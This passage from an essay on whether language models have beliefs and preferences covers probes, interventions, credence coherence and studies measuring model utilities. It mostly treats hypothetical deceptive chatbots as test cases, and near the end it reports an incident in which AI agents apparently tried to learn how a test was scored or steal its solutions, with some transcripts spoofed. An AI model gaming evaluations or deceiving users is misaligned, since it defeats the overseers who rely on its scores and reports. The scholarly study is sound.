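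DeVita considers quasi-beliefs an inadequate solution, because they keep the vocabulary of psychology but remove its content. A model might have rich states of its own that no human term fits, and the interpreter would miss them. He proposes to describe models with what he calls cognitive graphs, which use no psychological terms. A graph shows how a system gets from a query, through its store of information, to an output. It can represent three kinds of state:

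- **K-state**, similar to knowledge: the system returns a single correct answer, such as that the sky is blue.
- **B-state**, similar to belief: the output comes with a degree of certainty between 0 and 1.
- **D-state**, similar to desire: the system ranks the possible outputs by some goal and returns the highest.

The graphs may avoid misleading words, but they seem to be at least as easy to attribute as quasi-beliefs. For example, a search engine that returns the right answer appears to be in a K-state. The interpreter also has to know the goal by which the system ranks its outputs to draw a D-state, and finding that goal was the original problem. DeVita leaves it to others to connect the graphs with experiments, and accepts that the graphs may turn out to agree with quasi-interpretivist explanations.

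His point about our instincts is good, but interpretivists can accept it. On Lederman and Mahowald's account, the impression that ELIZA has a mind is no evidence that it does, because another explanation predicts its behaviour better. Their scheme therefore doesn't attribute beliefs to everything we can describe as having them.

DeVita also objects that models lack the architecture that underlies human and animal psychology. Lederman and Mahowald reply to this kind of objection that ancient people correctly attributed beliefs to one another despite holding false theories about the body, and that aliens who behaved much like us could plausibly have beliefs even if they were built quite differently inside. A functionalist could accept both examples and still want to know whether anything in the model plays the role of a belief. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*,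 trace disputes about models to deeper disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, and this seems to be one such dispute.

The danger of attributing too much also depends on what we take an attribution to imply. DeVita worries that words like "believes" will suggest that a model has the same psychological states as a living thing. Lederman and Mahowald use these words in a much more modest sense. On many philosophical views, rabbits, spiders and fish have beliefs and desires, so having them does not imply being close to superintelligence. Lederman and Mahowald are also sceptical that language models are conscious. An interpreter who follows them can say that Ann's chatbot believes C is the better contract, if that explains its replies well enough, without implying that it feels anything.

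## Looking for belief and desire inside a language model

Suppose Ann's chatbot recommends contract C in nearly every conversation, and the best explanation is that it believes C is the better contract. For an interpretivist, that is enough to attribute the belief. A functionalist also has to find a state inside the network that carries the information that C is better, makes the chatbot recommend C, and combines with other states as a belief would. For example, if the chatbot wanted to cheat Ann, the same state should make it recommend the worse contract, D.

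There is also a practical reason to look inside. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that bets work poorly on language models. We could offer a chatbot a choice between a dollar if one claim is true and a dollar if another is, but it can't receive the money, and it isn't clear that it would care about money if it could. The ticket method relies on Ann wanting the prize, so it fails here for the same reason. But researchers can read every number inside a network, change any of them, and start again from exactly the same state, which nobody can do with Ann.

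Some of these numbers are weights, which are learned in training and then stay fixed. Others are activations, which the network computes anew each time it processes a text. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, matches weights and activations to two kinds of attitude. Ann believes that Paris is the capital of France even when she is asleep, and a network would hold a standing belief like this in its weights. A judgement the network is currently making would correspond to its activations.

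Propositional interpretability is Chalmers's name for explaining a system by its attitudes to whole claims, such as beliefs, desires and credences. This requires more than finding out which concepts a network is using, because a network in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". It also requires identifying the system's attitude to the claim, since a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that wants a war. Chalmers counts Lewis's attempt to interpret Karl as a project of this kind. Lewis imagined an all-knowing interpreter. A model's developers actually know the numbers inside the network, but they still have to work out which attitudes those numbers amount to.

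### Reading a state and changing it

The usual tool is a probe, a small separate program that predicts something about a text from the network's activations alone. To build a probe for truth, researchers feed the network many sentences that they know to be true or false and record the activations at one stage of processing. They train the probe to tell the two groups apart, then test it on new sentences.

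Suppose the activations were only two numbers, a and b (in real models there are thousands), and training produced this probe, for which a positive score means "true":

score = 2a − b

If "Paris is in France" gives a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, it scores 2.5. If "Penguins can fly" gives a = −1 and b = 0.5, it scores −2.5.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, describes a success with this method. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. The model learned to suggest legal moves. The researchers then trained probes to predict from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

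This doesn't show that Othello-GPT itself keeps track of the board. Its activations might only record the list of moves, and the probe might have learned the rules of Othello and computed the board from that list. Even if the activations do represent the board, the model might not use that representation to choose its moves.

To find out, researchers change the activations so that the probe would give a different answer, then let the network continue. In the two-number example, subtracting 2 from a and adding 1 to b changes the score for "Paris is in France" from 2.5 to −2.5. If the network now answers as though Paris were somewhere else, it was using the state that the probe found. If its answers stay the same, the probe probably found information that the network carries but doesn't use.

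Li and colleagues made changes of this kind to individual squares, and Othello-GPT's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. This is better evidence than a drop in performance would have been. A clumsy change might make a network's answers worse by damaging something unrelated, but such damage wouldn't normally produce the right moves for a different board.

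### Whether the state represents anything

Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions from philosophical theories of representation and argue that language models meet all of them to some degree. Probes and interventions test two of these conditions, that a state carries information and that it has effects. The other three are that the system reasons with the state roughly as everyday psychology predicts, that the state's structure mirrors what it represents, and that a selection process produced the state.

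The best evidence of reasoning comes from Adam Shai and colleagues, who trained networks on sequences of symbols produced by a process with hidden states. The activations came to encode how likely each hidden state was, given the symbols so far. This looks much like having credences about something unobserved. However, some models that had learned "A is B" failed to conclude that B is A, and some researchers think Othello-GPT relies on thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general ones. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that in such cases the representations may exist but be very complex and sensitive to context. That would be a problem for a functionalist, because beliefs ought to combine with one another in fairly general ways.

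The evidence on structure includes an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-3 a few examples that matched names for reds to the numbers computers use for colours. The model could then match names for blues to numbers as well, so it must have picked up how the two groups of colours are related. As for selection, a toad has states that respond to small, dark, moving things because those states helped its ancestors catch flies. Training similarly keeps the weights that reduce a network's errors.

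Goldstein and Levinstein reject the objection that a model trained only on text can't represent rain because it has no contact with the world. They reply that rain causes people to write about rain, and the writing affects the model. They add that a barometer represents a coming storm although neither causes the other, since a drop in air pressure causes both. The objection also wouldn't apply to models that process images from a camera.

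### Criteria for a belief

A state can represent rain without being a belief that it is raining. It might be a supposition, or part of a story. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling an internal state a belief, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** the state is mostly right about matters on which we would expect the model to be right.
- **Coherence:** it gives related claims compatible values, so that a claim and its negation don't both come out true, and rewording a claim makes no difference.
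- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way across subjects, such as cities and arithmetic.
- **Use:** the model uses it as a belief in working out what to say.

Herrmann and Levinstein use accuracy in the role that charity had in interpreting Karl. Under Lewis's version of charity, a model trained on false text should count as having reasonable false beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that this is tenable in principle, but they prefer accuracy because it is much easier to check and because true beliefs explain a model's successes in a way that merely reasonable ones don't.

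An experiment by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell shows why accuracy alone is not enough. Their probes for truth did very well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that none of the sentences contained a negation. When they added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing.

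The probes therefore met the standard of accuracy only on the original kind of sentence. They failed on coherence, since they couldn't reliably give a sentence and its negation opposite values, and on uniformity, since they didn't work on a new class of sentences. The test did not cover use. These probes didn't find beliefs in the model, though it may still have had them.

Later work by Lennart Bürger and colleagues, which Friedman and Duede discuss, suggests what might have gone wrong. They found two signals in the activations. One tracks truth in general, and the other reverses when a sentence contains a negation. A simplified version, with each signal either +1 or −1, looks like this:

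| Sentence | General signal | Reversing signal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Penguins can fly | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not the capital of France | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Penguins cannot fly | +1 | −1 | 0 |

A probe that adds the two signals classifies both plain sentences correctly but gives no information about whether the negated ones are true. This can't be the full explanation, because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did poorly even when trained on other negated sentences, from which they could have learned to ignore the reversing signal.

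Coherence alone is also too weak a test. The claims that most Westerners believe are roughly coherent, so a probe that tested only for coherence might find a state that tracks popular opinion. More data wouldn't easily solve this problem, because researchers have to train probes on settled facts, and most people who have heard of a settled fact believe it.

Use is the hardest criterion to test. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers shift the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that state as a belief. But the effect of a belief also depends on what the model wants, since a model trying to deceive can use the same true beliefs as one trying to give honest advice.

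We can turn this into a test of whether a state combines with desires properly. Suppose researchers find a state in Ann's chatbot that seems to mean that C is the better contract. They could reverse it both in ordinary conversations and in ones where they have told the chatbot to play a crooked salesman. If the state is a belief, the recommendations should be:

| | State unchanged | State reversed |
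|---|---|---|
| Chatbot wants to help Ann | C | D |
| Chatbot wants to cheat Ann | D | C |

A state that only made the chatbot more likely to write the letter C would produce C in both rows of the first column. The full pattern would be good evidence that the chatbot has one state that represents which contract is better and another that represents what to do about it.

### Whether there is a desire for the belief to serve

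Goldstein and Levinstein are more confident that models represent the world than that they have desires. A desire requires a fairly stable disposition to act, and it isn't obvious that producing text is acting. But they argue that a person who could act only by writing could still have beliefs and desires. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. An early version of ChatGPT tended to make higher offers after playing the responder, which suggests it adjusted its play to what another player might accept.

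Coding agents provide stronger evidence. They break a task into parts, write the code, run tests and try another approach when the tests fail. A natural explanation is that the agent wants the program to work. Goldstein and Levinstein mention several complications: the user sets the goal, many agents start each session with no memory of the last, and training may have produced a patchwork of tendencies rather than a unified set of aims.

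The first of these seems the least serious. Ann can want to finish a task even if her employer set it. The lack of memory only limits how long a desire could last. A patchwork would matter more, since its parts might push the agent towards different goals, with no fact about which goal it preferred.

A related worry is that small changes in a prompt can change what a model does. One reply is that the model has a stable desire, such as to please the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe in order to satisfy it. This reply could explain away any inconsistency if applied freely, but the interpreter could check it with a trustworthy probe. If the state for "C is better" stays the same while the recommendations vary, the model has a stable belief that it doesn't always express. If the state varies along with the recommendations, lying doesn't explain the inconsistency.

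### The charge that internal methods are fragile

Friedman and Duede think that the evidence from probes and interventions is too fragile to support attributions like these. Researchers list what beliefs do, find a state that does those things, and conclude that it is a belief. But another kind of state might do the same things, such as acceptance, which the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished from belief. Accepting a claim means treating it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. When Ann says that rain is 60% likely, the chatbot may believe her, or it may accept her figure only to answer her. Either way, its activations would encode the figure, and changing them would change its advice.

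We distinguish belief from acceptance in people by varying the circumstances. A belief should respond to evidence but not change just because more is at stake, while what someone accepts may well change with the stakes. An interpreter could show the chatbot a forecast that gives a 20% chance of rain, or tell it that Ann will lose her house if the bet goes wrong. Friedman and Duede doubt that existing probes are fine-grained enough to tell belief from acceptance without such tests. They raise the same doubt about agents whose information depends on the situation, as in Elga and Rayo's access tables, because a probe trained in one situation might miss what guides the agent in another.

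They also worry that probes reflect what researchers expect to find. Probes on Othello-GPT give very different results when researchers label the squares "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

Even a clear finding about what happens inside a model can be ambiguous. When a model writes a rhyming couplet, it can represent the final word before it reaches the end of the line. In one case the model seemed to have settled on one rhyme, but another possible rhyme still influenced how it wrote the line. Iwan Williams took this as evidence that the model hadn't committed itself in the way a person with an intention would. Friedman and Duede reply that people with a plan often keep a second one available and shape the first so that they can switch.

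Friedman and Duede recommend starting with behaviour across many kinds of conversation, varying the prompt, the tools available to the model and the text it has already read. In an experiment they cite, Jiayi Geng and colleagues asked models for their views on questions such as banning single-use plastics, then observed whether the models chose disposable or reusable utensils. After the models had debated the question or read about it, both their stated views and their choices shifted. Friedman and Duede think this matters for knowing when to trust a model, whether or not it has beliefs.

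A defender of internal methods can accept most of this. Interventions already test behaviour, since researchers observe what the model does afterwards. Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria of uniformity and use also require evidence from many contexts, and researchers can run a probe in every condition that Friedman and Duede want to vary. Suppose the chatbot stops recommending C once it learns that Ann's house is at stake. It may have become less confident of rain or more cautious on her behalf, and its advice alone may not show which. A probe could show whether its internal state for rain had changed.

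Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods may produce important results, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about how much weight to give the methods. They seem right that nobody should attribute a belief from a probe alone. But behaviour alone isn't always enough to separate beliefs from values, and a good probe is one of the few things that might help. Good probes are hard to build, as the experiment with negations showed.

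### Which systems fix a state's normal role

Lewis appeals to the role a state typically plays in creatures of a kind. For Karl, the kind is human beings, but it is much less clear which systems we should count as a chatbot's kind.

We could define a state's typical role as the role it plays in most conversations across all running copies of the same network. The copies have the same weights, so the differences between them come from their conversations. This definition allows for mistakes, since Ann's chatbot may have recommended D while in the state that usually makes it recommend C.

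But the result depends on what people use the chatbot for. Suppose a state becomes active for claims that are true in the real world when someone asks a factual question, and for claims that are true in the story when someone is writing fiction. The state typically tracks real-world truth if 90% of conversations are factual, but it typically tracks truth in a story if more novelists start using the chatbot and 90% of conversations become fiction. It would be strange if the chatbot's beliefs about Ann's contracts depended on how many novelists use it.

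Counting all language models of a similar design doesn't work well either. Two networks trained separately may use quite different activations for the same purpose, so they may share no state whose typical role we could look for. We could match states across networks by the roles they play, but then we couldn't say that a state in one network was a belief despite playing an unusual role there.

Further training can also make it unclear which kind a network belongs to. Suppose developers copy a network and train the copy until one of its states no longer does what it did in the original. The copy might be a defective member of the old kind, like Lewis's faulty calculator, or a normal member of a new kind. If its kind depends on how many copies are running, starting more of them could change what each one believes.

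Drawing on Goldstein and Levinstein's condition about selection, we could define a state's normal role as the one training selected it for, however often it plays that role now. The number of novelists would then make no difference, and a state could still fail to play its normal role. Elliott thought functionalists who gave up the statistical reading would need another account of what makes a role normal, and this is one. It works less neatly when different stages of training reward different things. An interpreter should at least say which systems and conversations she is counting, though the choice doesn't matter if the state plays the same role in every plausible set.

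### Whether a model ought to be coherent

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that whether a language model has beliefs depends on which stages of training it has been through. The standard for beliefs is truth, so it is a mistake to believe falsely that you are the head chef at a French restaurant, but not to imagine it. A model trained only to predict text is instead held to the standard of matching its training text. Even if it builds an accurate picture of the world, that picture is only a means to better predictions. The paper concludes that such a model has no beliefs and is arational, like a toaster, so contradicting itself doesn't make it irrational. Further training that rewards truthful answers can make truth the standard for the model's states, and then it ought to be coherent.

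Herrmann and Levinstein object to this kind of argument. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and people still came to track the truth because it helped them do that. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that tracking the truth is different from having truth as a standard. But if the process that produced a state sets its standard, the standard for human beliefs would seem to be reproduction rather than truth. Hofweber and colleagues also admit that human raters can reward only what the raters think is true, so the distinction between the two kinds of model may be less sharp than they suggest.

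To apply norms of probability, Hofweber and colleagues need a way to assign credences to a model. They ask it "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities it gives to all the ways of agreeing, as(p), and all the ways of disagreeing, ds(p). Its credence in p is then

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

This leaves out replies that avoid the question. Suppose we ask Ann's chatbot whether contract C pays whenever it rains. If the chatbot has a 0.45 probability of agreeing, 0.15 of disagreeing and 0.4 of replying some other way, its credence in the claim is 0.75. If we then ask whether the claim is false, and the chatbot is equally likely to agree and disagree, its credence in the negation is 0.5, so the two credences add up to 1.25.

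The argument that this is a defect, due to James Joyce, depends on accuracy. We can measure the inaccuracy of a set of credences by taking the gap between each credence and the truth (1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one), squaring it, and adding up the results. For the chatbot and a coherent alternative, this gives:

| Credences in the claim and its negation | Inaccuracy if the claim is true | Inaccuracy if it is false |
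|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| 0.625 and 0.375 | 0.28 | 0.78 |

Joyce proved that for any incoherent credences, some coherent credences are closer to the truth whatever the facts are. A model that aims at the truth therefore has a reason to be coherent.

An incoherent answer may mean that a model reasoned badly, or that it faithfully learned from people who contradict one another. Peter Hase and colleagues trained a model on partly artificial text whose coherence they could control. The model's probabilities seemed to follow how incoherent the text was, but the model fell far short of the ideal when it had to revise its beliefs. Developers can't run this check on ordinary chatbots, because nobody knows exactly how incoherent their training text is.

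The definition of credence also assumes that a model says what it believes, and Hofweber and colleagues say that it won't work for a model that can lie. If Ann's chatbot is playing the crooked salesman, it will probably agree that D is the better contract, and the formula will assign it a high credence in that claim. To find out that it really believes C is better, the interpreter would have to look at how it uses the information elsewhere, or find a probe that meets all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria.

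## Testing whether a language model's preferences are stable

Before attributing a stable value to a chatbot, an interpreter has to check that its choices don't depend on things that shouldn't matter, such as which option comes first. In one way this is easier with a chatbot than with a person, because in a new conversation the chatbot won't remember its earlier answers or try to be consistent with them. But it will usually give an answer even if it has no preference, so even a large number of answers may reveal nothing about what it values.

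### A procedure in five steps

Suppose the interpreter wants to know whether the chatbot would rather write a limerick or proofread a bus timetable. She could proceed as follows:

1. Choose simple comparisons, between options that the chatbot can describe correctly when asked. She has the same reason for this as for trusting Ann's bets over the contracts.
2. Ask each question many times, with the options in both orders and the question in several wordings. Some versions should allow the answer "no preference".
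3. Find the utilities that best fit the answers.
4. Use those utilities to predict choices that played no part in the fitting.
5. Give the chatbot a task in which it could act on the preference, and see whether it does.

The wordings in the second step have to mean the same thing, which is harder than it sounds. *Value Leakage* (2026) has models rate activities from 0 to 100 in several wordings. In one, the model rates how much it would like the user to do the activity, and in another, how much it would enjoy the activity. A model could give different answers without being inconsistent, just as Ann might want her neighbour to take up gardening but not want to garden herself.

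A single word in a question can also bias a model's answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment that used mathematical comparisons with correct answers. Models' answers were biased towards whichever of the words "more", "less" or "equal" appeared in the question, even when the questions were logically equivalent. The interpreter should therefore ask both which task the chatbot would like more and which it would like less.

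She should probably also ask for choices rather than prices. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person would pay for various items. If a model thinks someone would pay £8 for a mug and £3 for a pen, it should also think they would be indifferent between the mug and the pen plus £5. The models' answers did not fit any single utility function. These were judgements about other people's preferences, so they don't show that a model's own preferences are inconsistent. But the prices people put on bets also conflict with their choices, so asking for prices is a poor method to start with, because it gets inconsistent answers from both people and models.

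### Separating preference from position

Suppose the chatbot picks the limerick 90% of the time when it comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. We can treat each answer as the result of two influences, a preference for the limerick (d) and a pull towards whatever comes first (b). Measured in log-odds, they add when the limerick comes first and oppose each other when it comes second:

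- Limerick first: d + b = ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2
- Limerick second: d − b = ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.4

Adding the two lines and halving gives d ≈ 0.9. Subtracting and halving gives b ≈ 1.3. The chatbot has some preference for the limerick, but position has a larger effect. We could have seen this without logarithms, because position outweighs preference whenever the more popular option changes with the order.

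*DIAL* (2026) applies a model of this kind to language models that judge which of two texts is better. It defines the corrected preference as the preference when b is zero. In this example, the chatbot would then choose the limerick about 71% of the time. Averaging 90% and 40% gives 65%, which understates the preference, and the error grows with the effect of position. If b were 3 instead of 1.3, the same preference would produce 98% and 11%, which average about 54%.

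The preference gaps estimated from averaged answers also don't add up. Suppose the chatbot prefers the limerick to the timetable by 0.9 and the timetable to a tax form by 0.9, so it prefers the limerick to the tax form by 1.8. With b at 3, the gaps estimated from the averaged answers are 0.18, 0.18 and 0.45. The first two sum to 0.36 rather than 0.45, so no set of scores for the three tasks can produce all three gaps, even though the underlying preferences are consistent.

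The interpreter also needs enough answers. With ten answers in each order, the 95% range for d runs from about −0.3 to 2.1, so she couldn't be sure that the chatbot prefers the limerick. With a hundred in each order, the range narrows to between 0.5 and 1.3. It is quicker to read the probabilities the network gives to the letters A and B as its first token, as *Social Priors* (2026) does, and to run every pair in both orders.

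Position effects differ greatly between models. *BayesJudge* (2026) compares three models that judged summaries in pairs, and counts the cases in which reversing the order affected the verdict:

| Model | Cases affected | Chose the second summary both times | Chose the first both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 68 | 38 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 273 | 27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 794 | 1 |

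A model's position effect may be different when it is asked about its own preferences than when it judges summaries. Still, an interpreter who always gave a model like Haiku 4.5 the options in the same order could easily mistake a tendency to pick the second one for a value.

### Utilities from forced choices

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) started much of the recent work. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, and the newest dated from December 2024. They had to reply with only "A" or "B". For most experiments, the researchers ran each prompt ten times and combined the answers from both orders of the two outcomes.

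There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, so the researchers concentrated on those that seemed most informative, where the outcomes appeared close in value and had featured in few earlier questions. They then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome varies around an average μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

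where Φ turns the gap into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the limerick has an average utility of 1, the timetable 0 and the tax form −1, each with a variance of 0.5. The chatbot should then choose the limerick over the timetable 84% of the time, and the timetable over the tax form 84% of the time. It should also choose the limerick over the tax form 98% of the time, and the interpreter can predict this before asking. If it turned out to be 60%, the utilities would be a poor description of the chatbot.

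On this test, the fitted utilities of larger models predicted more of their remaining choices. For the largest models, the probability that three preferences formed a circle fell below 1%, compared with 25% for an agent that chose at random. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

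"Utility Engineering" tested whether the rankings depended on wording by varying the language, punctuation, phrasing and labels, and by putting the questions in the middle of long software logs. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly, but only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were tested this way. For those two models, the broad ranking of outcomes stays similar when the order of the options or the wording changes. For the other 21, we know only that a ranking fits their answers after combining the two orders.

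A high score on this kind of test is also less impressive than it looks, because many of the pairs are lopsided. Nearly anyone could predict that a model will prefer a fall in global poverty to an asteroid impact, and a model that was only imitating a sensible assistant would make the same choice. The interpreter learns more from predicting choices between outcomes that are close in value.

Mazeika and colleagues found that models often had no clear favourite in close cases and chose by position. GPT-4o always chose "A" when the options were $3,000 and a car, whichever came first. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it took the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it took the car. They concluded that a model that has to choose can express indifference by always answering "A". As evidence, they report that utilities predicted choices much better when they combined the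 two orders, which counted these answers as 50–50.

This explanation is plausible, but a constant bias towards the first option would explain the car example equally well. The bias would determine the answer near $3,000, where the preference is weak, but a stronger preference would override it at $1,000 and $10,000. A model with a mild preference would also answer "A" nearly every time if the bias were strong enough, so that pattern alone doesn't show indifference. Adding a third answer, "no preference", could help distinguish the two explanations. If GPT-4o gives that answer at $3,000 in both orders, but not at $1,000 or $10,000, the case for indifference is much stronger.

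### Allowing the model not to choose

In the most widely discussed result of *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested the same model on two rating scales. A four-point scale with no neutral option produced a ranking of countries, much as in the original experiment. On a five-point scale with a neutral middle option, GPT-4o consistently valued lives equally.

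A defender of the original result could say that GPT-4o was trained to give the neutral answer, and that its choices are more revealing. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny having such a preference when someone asks outright. Their better argument is that if GPT-4o were only breaking ties between countries, it would choose the larger number of lives whenever the numbers differ, and the exchange rate would come out close to one.

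But the exchange rate comes from a fitted curve, which can exaggerate. For each country, the researchers fitted

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

where N is the number of lives. If a is the same for two countries and their values of b differ by g, the exchange rate between them is e^(g/a). With a = 1, it takes a gap of 2.3 to produce a rate of ten to one. With a = 0.25, a gap of 0.58 is enough. A model that responds only weakly to the number of lives can therefore appear to hold an extreme view about countries, although the gap between them is small. An interpreter who suspects this should look at the direct choices, such as one life in Japan against two in the United States, and offer a neutral answer as well.

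It seems safest to say only that GPT-4o leaned towards some countries when it had to choose, not that it values one life as much as ten others. A preference that disappears when the agent is allowed to decline to choose does not count as a stable value.

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) shows that measured preferences can depend heavily on whether models may give a neutral answer. The researchers asked 24 models which of two values mattered more, such as truthfulness or privacy, and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". Depending on the model, between 48% and 100% of the answers were neutral. A forced choice would have turned all of those answers into preferences.

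### Stated values and choices in context

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principles a model endorses in general terms with the decisions it makes in detailed scenarios.

Mahajan and colleagues made this comparison for 16 values. They got a stated ranking by asking models about the values in the abstract, and a revealed ranking from 3,000 invented dilemmas in which each action served different values. A correlation of 1 between the rankings means they agree exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. When the models had to choose in both parts, the correlation varied widely across models. It rose considerably when they could give neutral answers about the abstract values but still had to choose in the dilemmas, from about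 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. When they could give neutral answers in both parts, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

The rankings left out neutral answers, so this result doesn't show that the models were consistent in the second version and inconsistent in the third. A model that answers "depends" in 90 of 100 comparisons is ranked on the other ten, and if it does the same in the dilemmas, there is little left to correlate. The second version seems to work because it keeps only the stated preferences that a model volunteers, which are more likely to show up in its other choices. An interpreter should treat the neutral answers as evidence too, since "depends" may accurately describe what a model values.

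Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own stated ranking as an instruction before presenting the dilemmas. This often lowered the correlation, including for every Claude model they tested. Apparently, a list as long as 16 values gives a model little guidance in a dilemma.

### From choices to actions

In a dilemma, a model only has to state its choice. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) also made 20 models perform the tasks they picked. The models tended to share certain preferences, picking technical work over work in real estate, explaining a concept over giving relationship advice, and well-written requests over badly written ones. Wang and colleagues argue that many of the preferences they found, including one for leisure, are not explained by what developers trained the models to do.

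*Social Priors* uses the same forced choice with 30 creative tasks and 30 tedious ones. It also varies whether a given task helps a user, helps someone else or has no reader. The models can opt out, and the researchers fix the utility of opting out at zero. Without this option, the interpreter could learn that Ann's chatbot prefers the limerick to the timetable, but not whether it would rather do neither.

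A model that has to do the task it chooses is doing more than stating a preference, but it does the work immediately, and we can't identify any burden the work places on it. A harder test is whether a model will work towards an outcome it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models from 2025 and 2026, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6 Plus.

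The researchers first measured each model's utilities for four kinds of outcomes: saving people of various religions, saving animals of various species, saving people of various nationalities, and adopting various policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The researchers then asked the models to write competition entries, which were essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations. Each prompt said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. Each model wrote one entry for an outcome it had ranked high and another for an outcome it had ranked low. Three other models compared the two entries in both orders, without being told which entry was for which outcome.

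Over 8,400 pairs of prompts, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, leaving out ties. That is indistinguishable from chance. The researchers then checked whether anything could change the quality of the work:

| Difference between the two prompts | Entry to watch | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred or a less preferred outcome | Preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| An urgent appeal to do well, or none | With the appeal | 76.8% |
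| "World-class" or merely "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, or no sponsor | Harmful outcome | 40.5% |

The second row rules out the explanation that the models were already doing their best or that the judges couldn't tell good work from bad. The last row suggests that the models took account of what the sponsor would fund. But the researchers chose those harmful outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, so the poorer work may come from a habit of holding back rather than a preference about the world.

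The low-ranked outcomes were arguably not bad enough, which weakens the result a little. In three of the four domains they still involved saving lives, and a person who would rather save dolphins than tuna might write an equally good essay for either. The result still counts against the claim that the fitted utilities measure how much a model wants something, because if they did, outcomes from the top third of a ranking should motivate it more than outcomes from the bottom third. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a consistent ranking is no evidence that the outcomes work as incentives, and this seems right.

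Other experiments have found some effect on behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed effects or none on how well they did tasks. Advising someone to donate to a charity is itself a choice between outcomes, so its agreement with other choices is not surprising. *Value Leakage* presents a more direct counterexample, in which models persisted at a task for longer or shorter depending on who would receive the resulting donation. Persistence and quality may respond to different things, so an interpreter who wants to attribute a desire should test for both.

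Testing is also difficult because an action can reflect poor planning as well as values. Suppose the chatbot shares a fish pond with another player and can take either five fish now and none later, or three now and four later. Taking five may look greedy, even though a greedy agent that planned ahead would take three and end up with seven. If the chatbot gives later fish a weight δ between 0 and 1, it takes the five when 5 > 3 + 4δ, that is, when δ is below 0.5.

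*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates values and errors together. Its model of an agent includes utilities for the agent's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. It also allows the agent to discount the future, look only one step ahead, repeat its last action or choose at random. The paper applies this model to language models playing three games in which players' interests partly conflict, one of them about a shared resource. Utilities from 15 standard preference tests did not consistently predict how the language models played. But when the paper's model was fitted to a language model's play in one game, it predicted play in the other two with some success.

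These results are encouraging for attributing values based on actions, but the researchers instructed the models to play 24 different characters, each with its own priorities. The results show that something about a character carries over from game to game, but they don't show what a model values when nobody has told it what to care about.

Motives are just as hard to establish outside experiments. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Three investigators had spent six days at OpenAI studying a security incident that involved OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they concluded from the agents' records that the main motive was to understand how a test was scored, and 7% of the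 transcripts they examined were spoofed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI had attributed a different motive to the agents, stealing the solutions to the test. Either motive could serve a further aim of getting a high score.

### Whether beliefs hold under pressure

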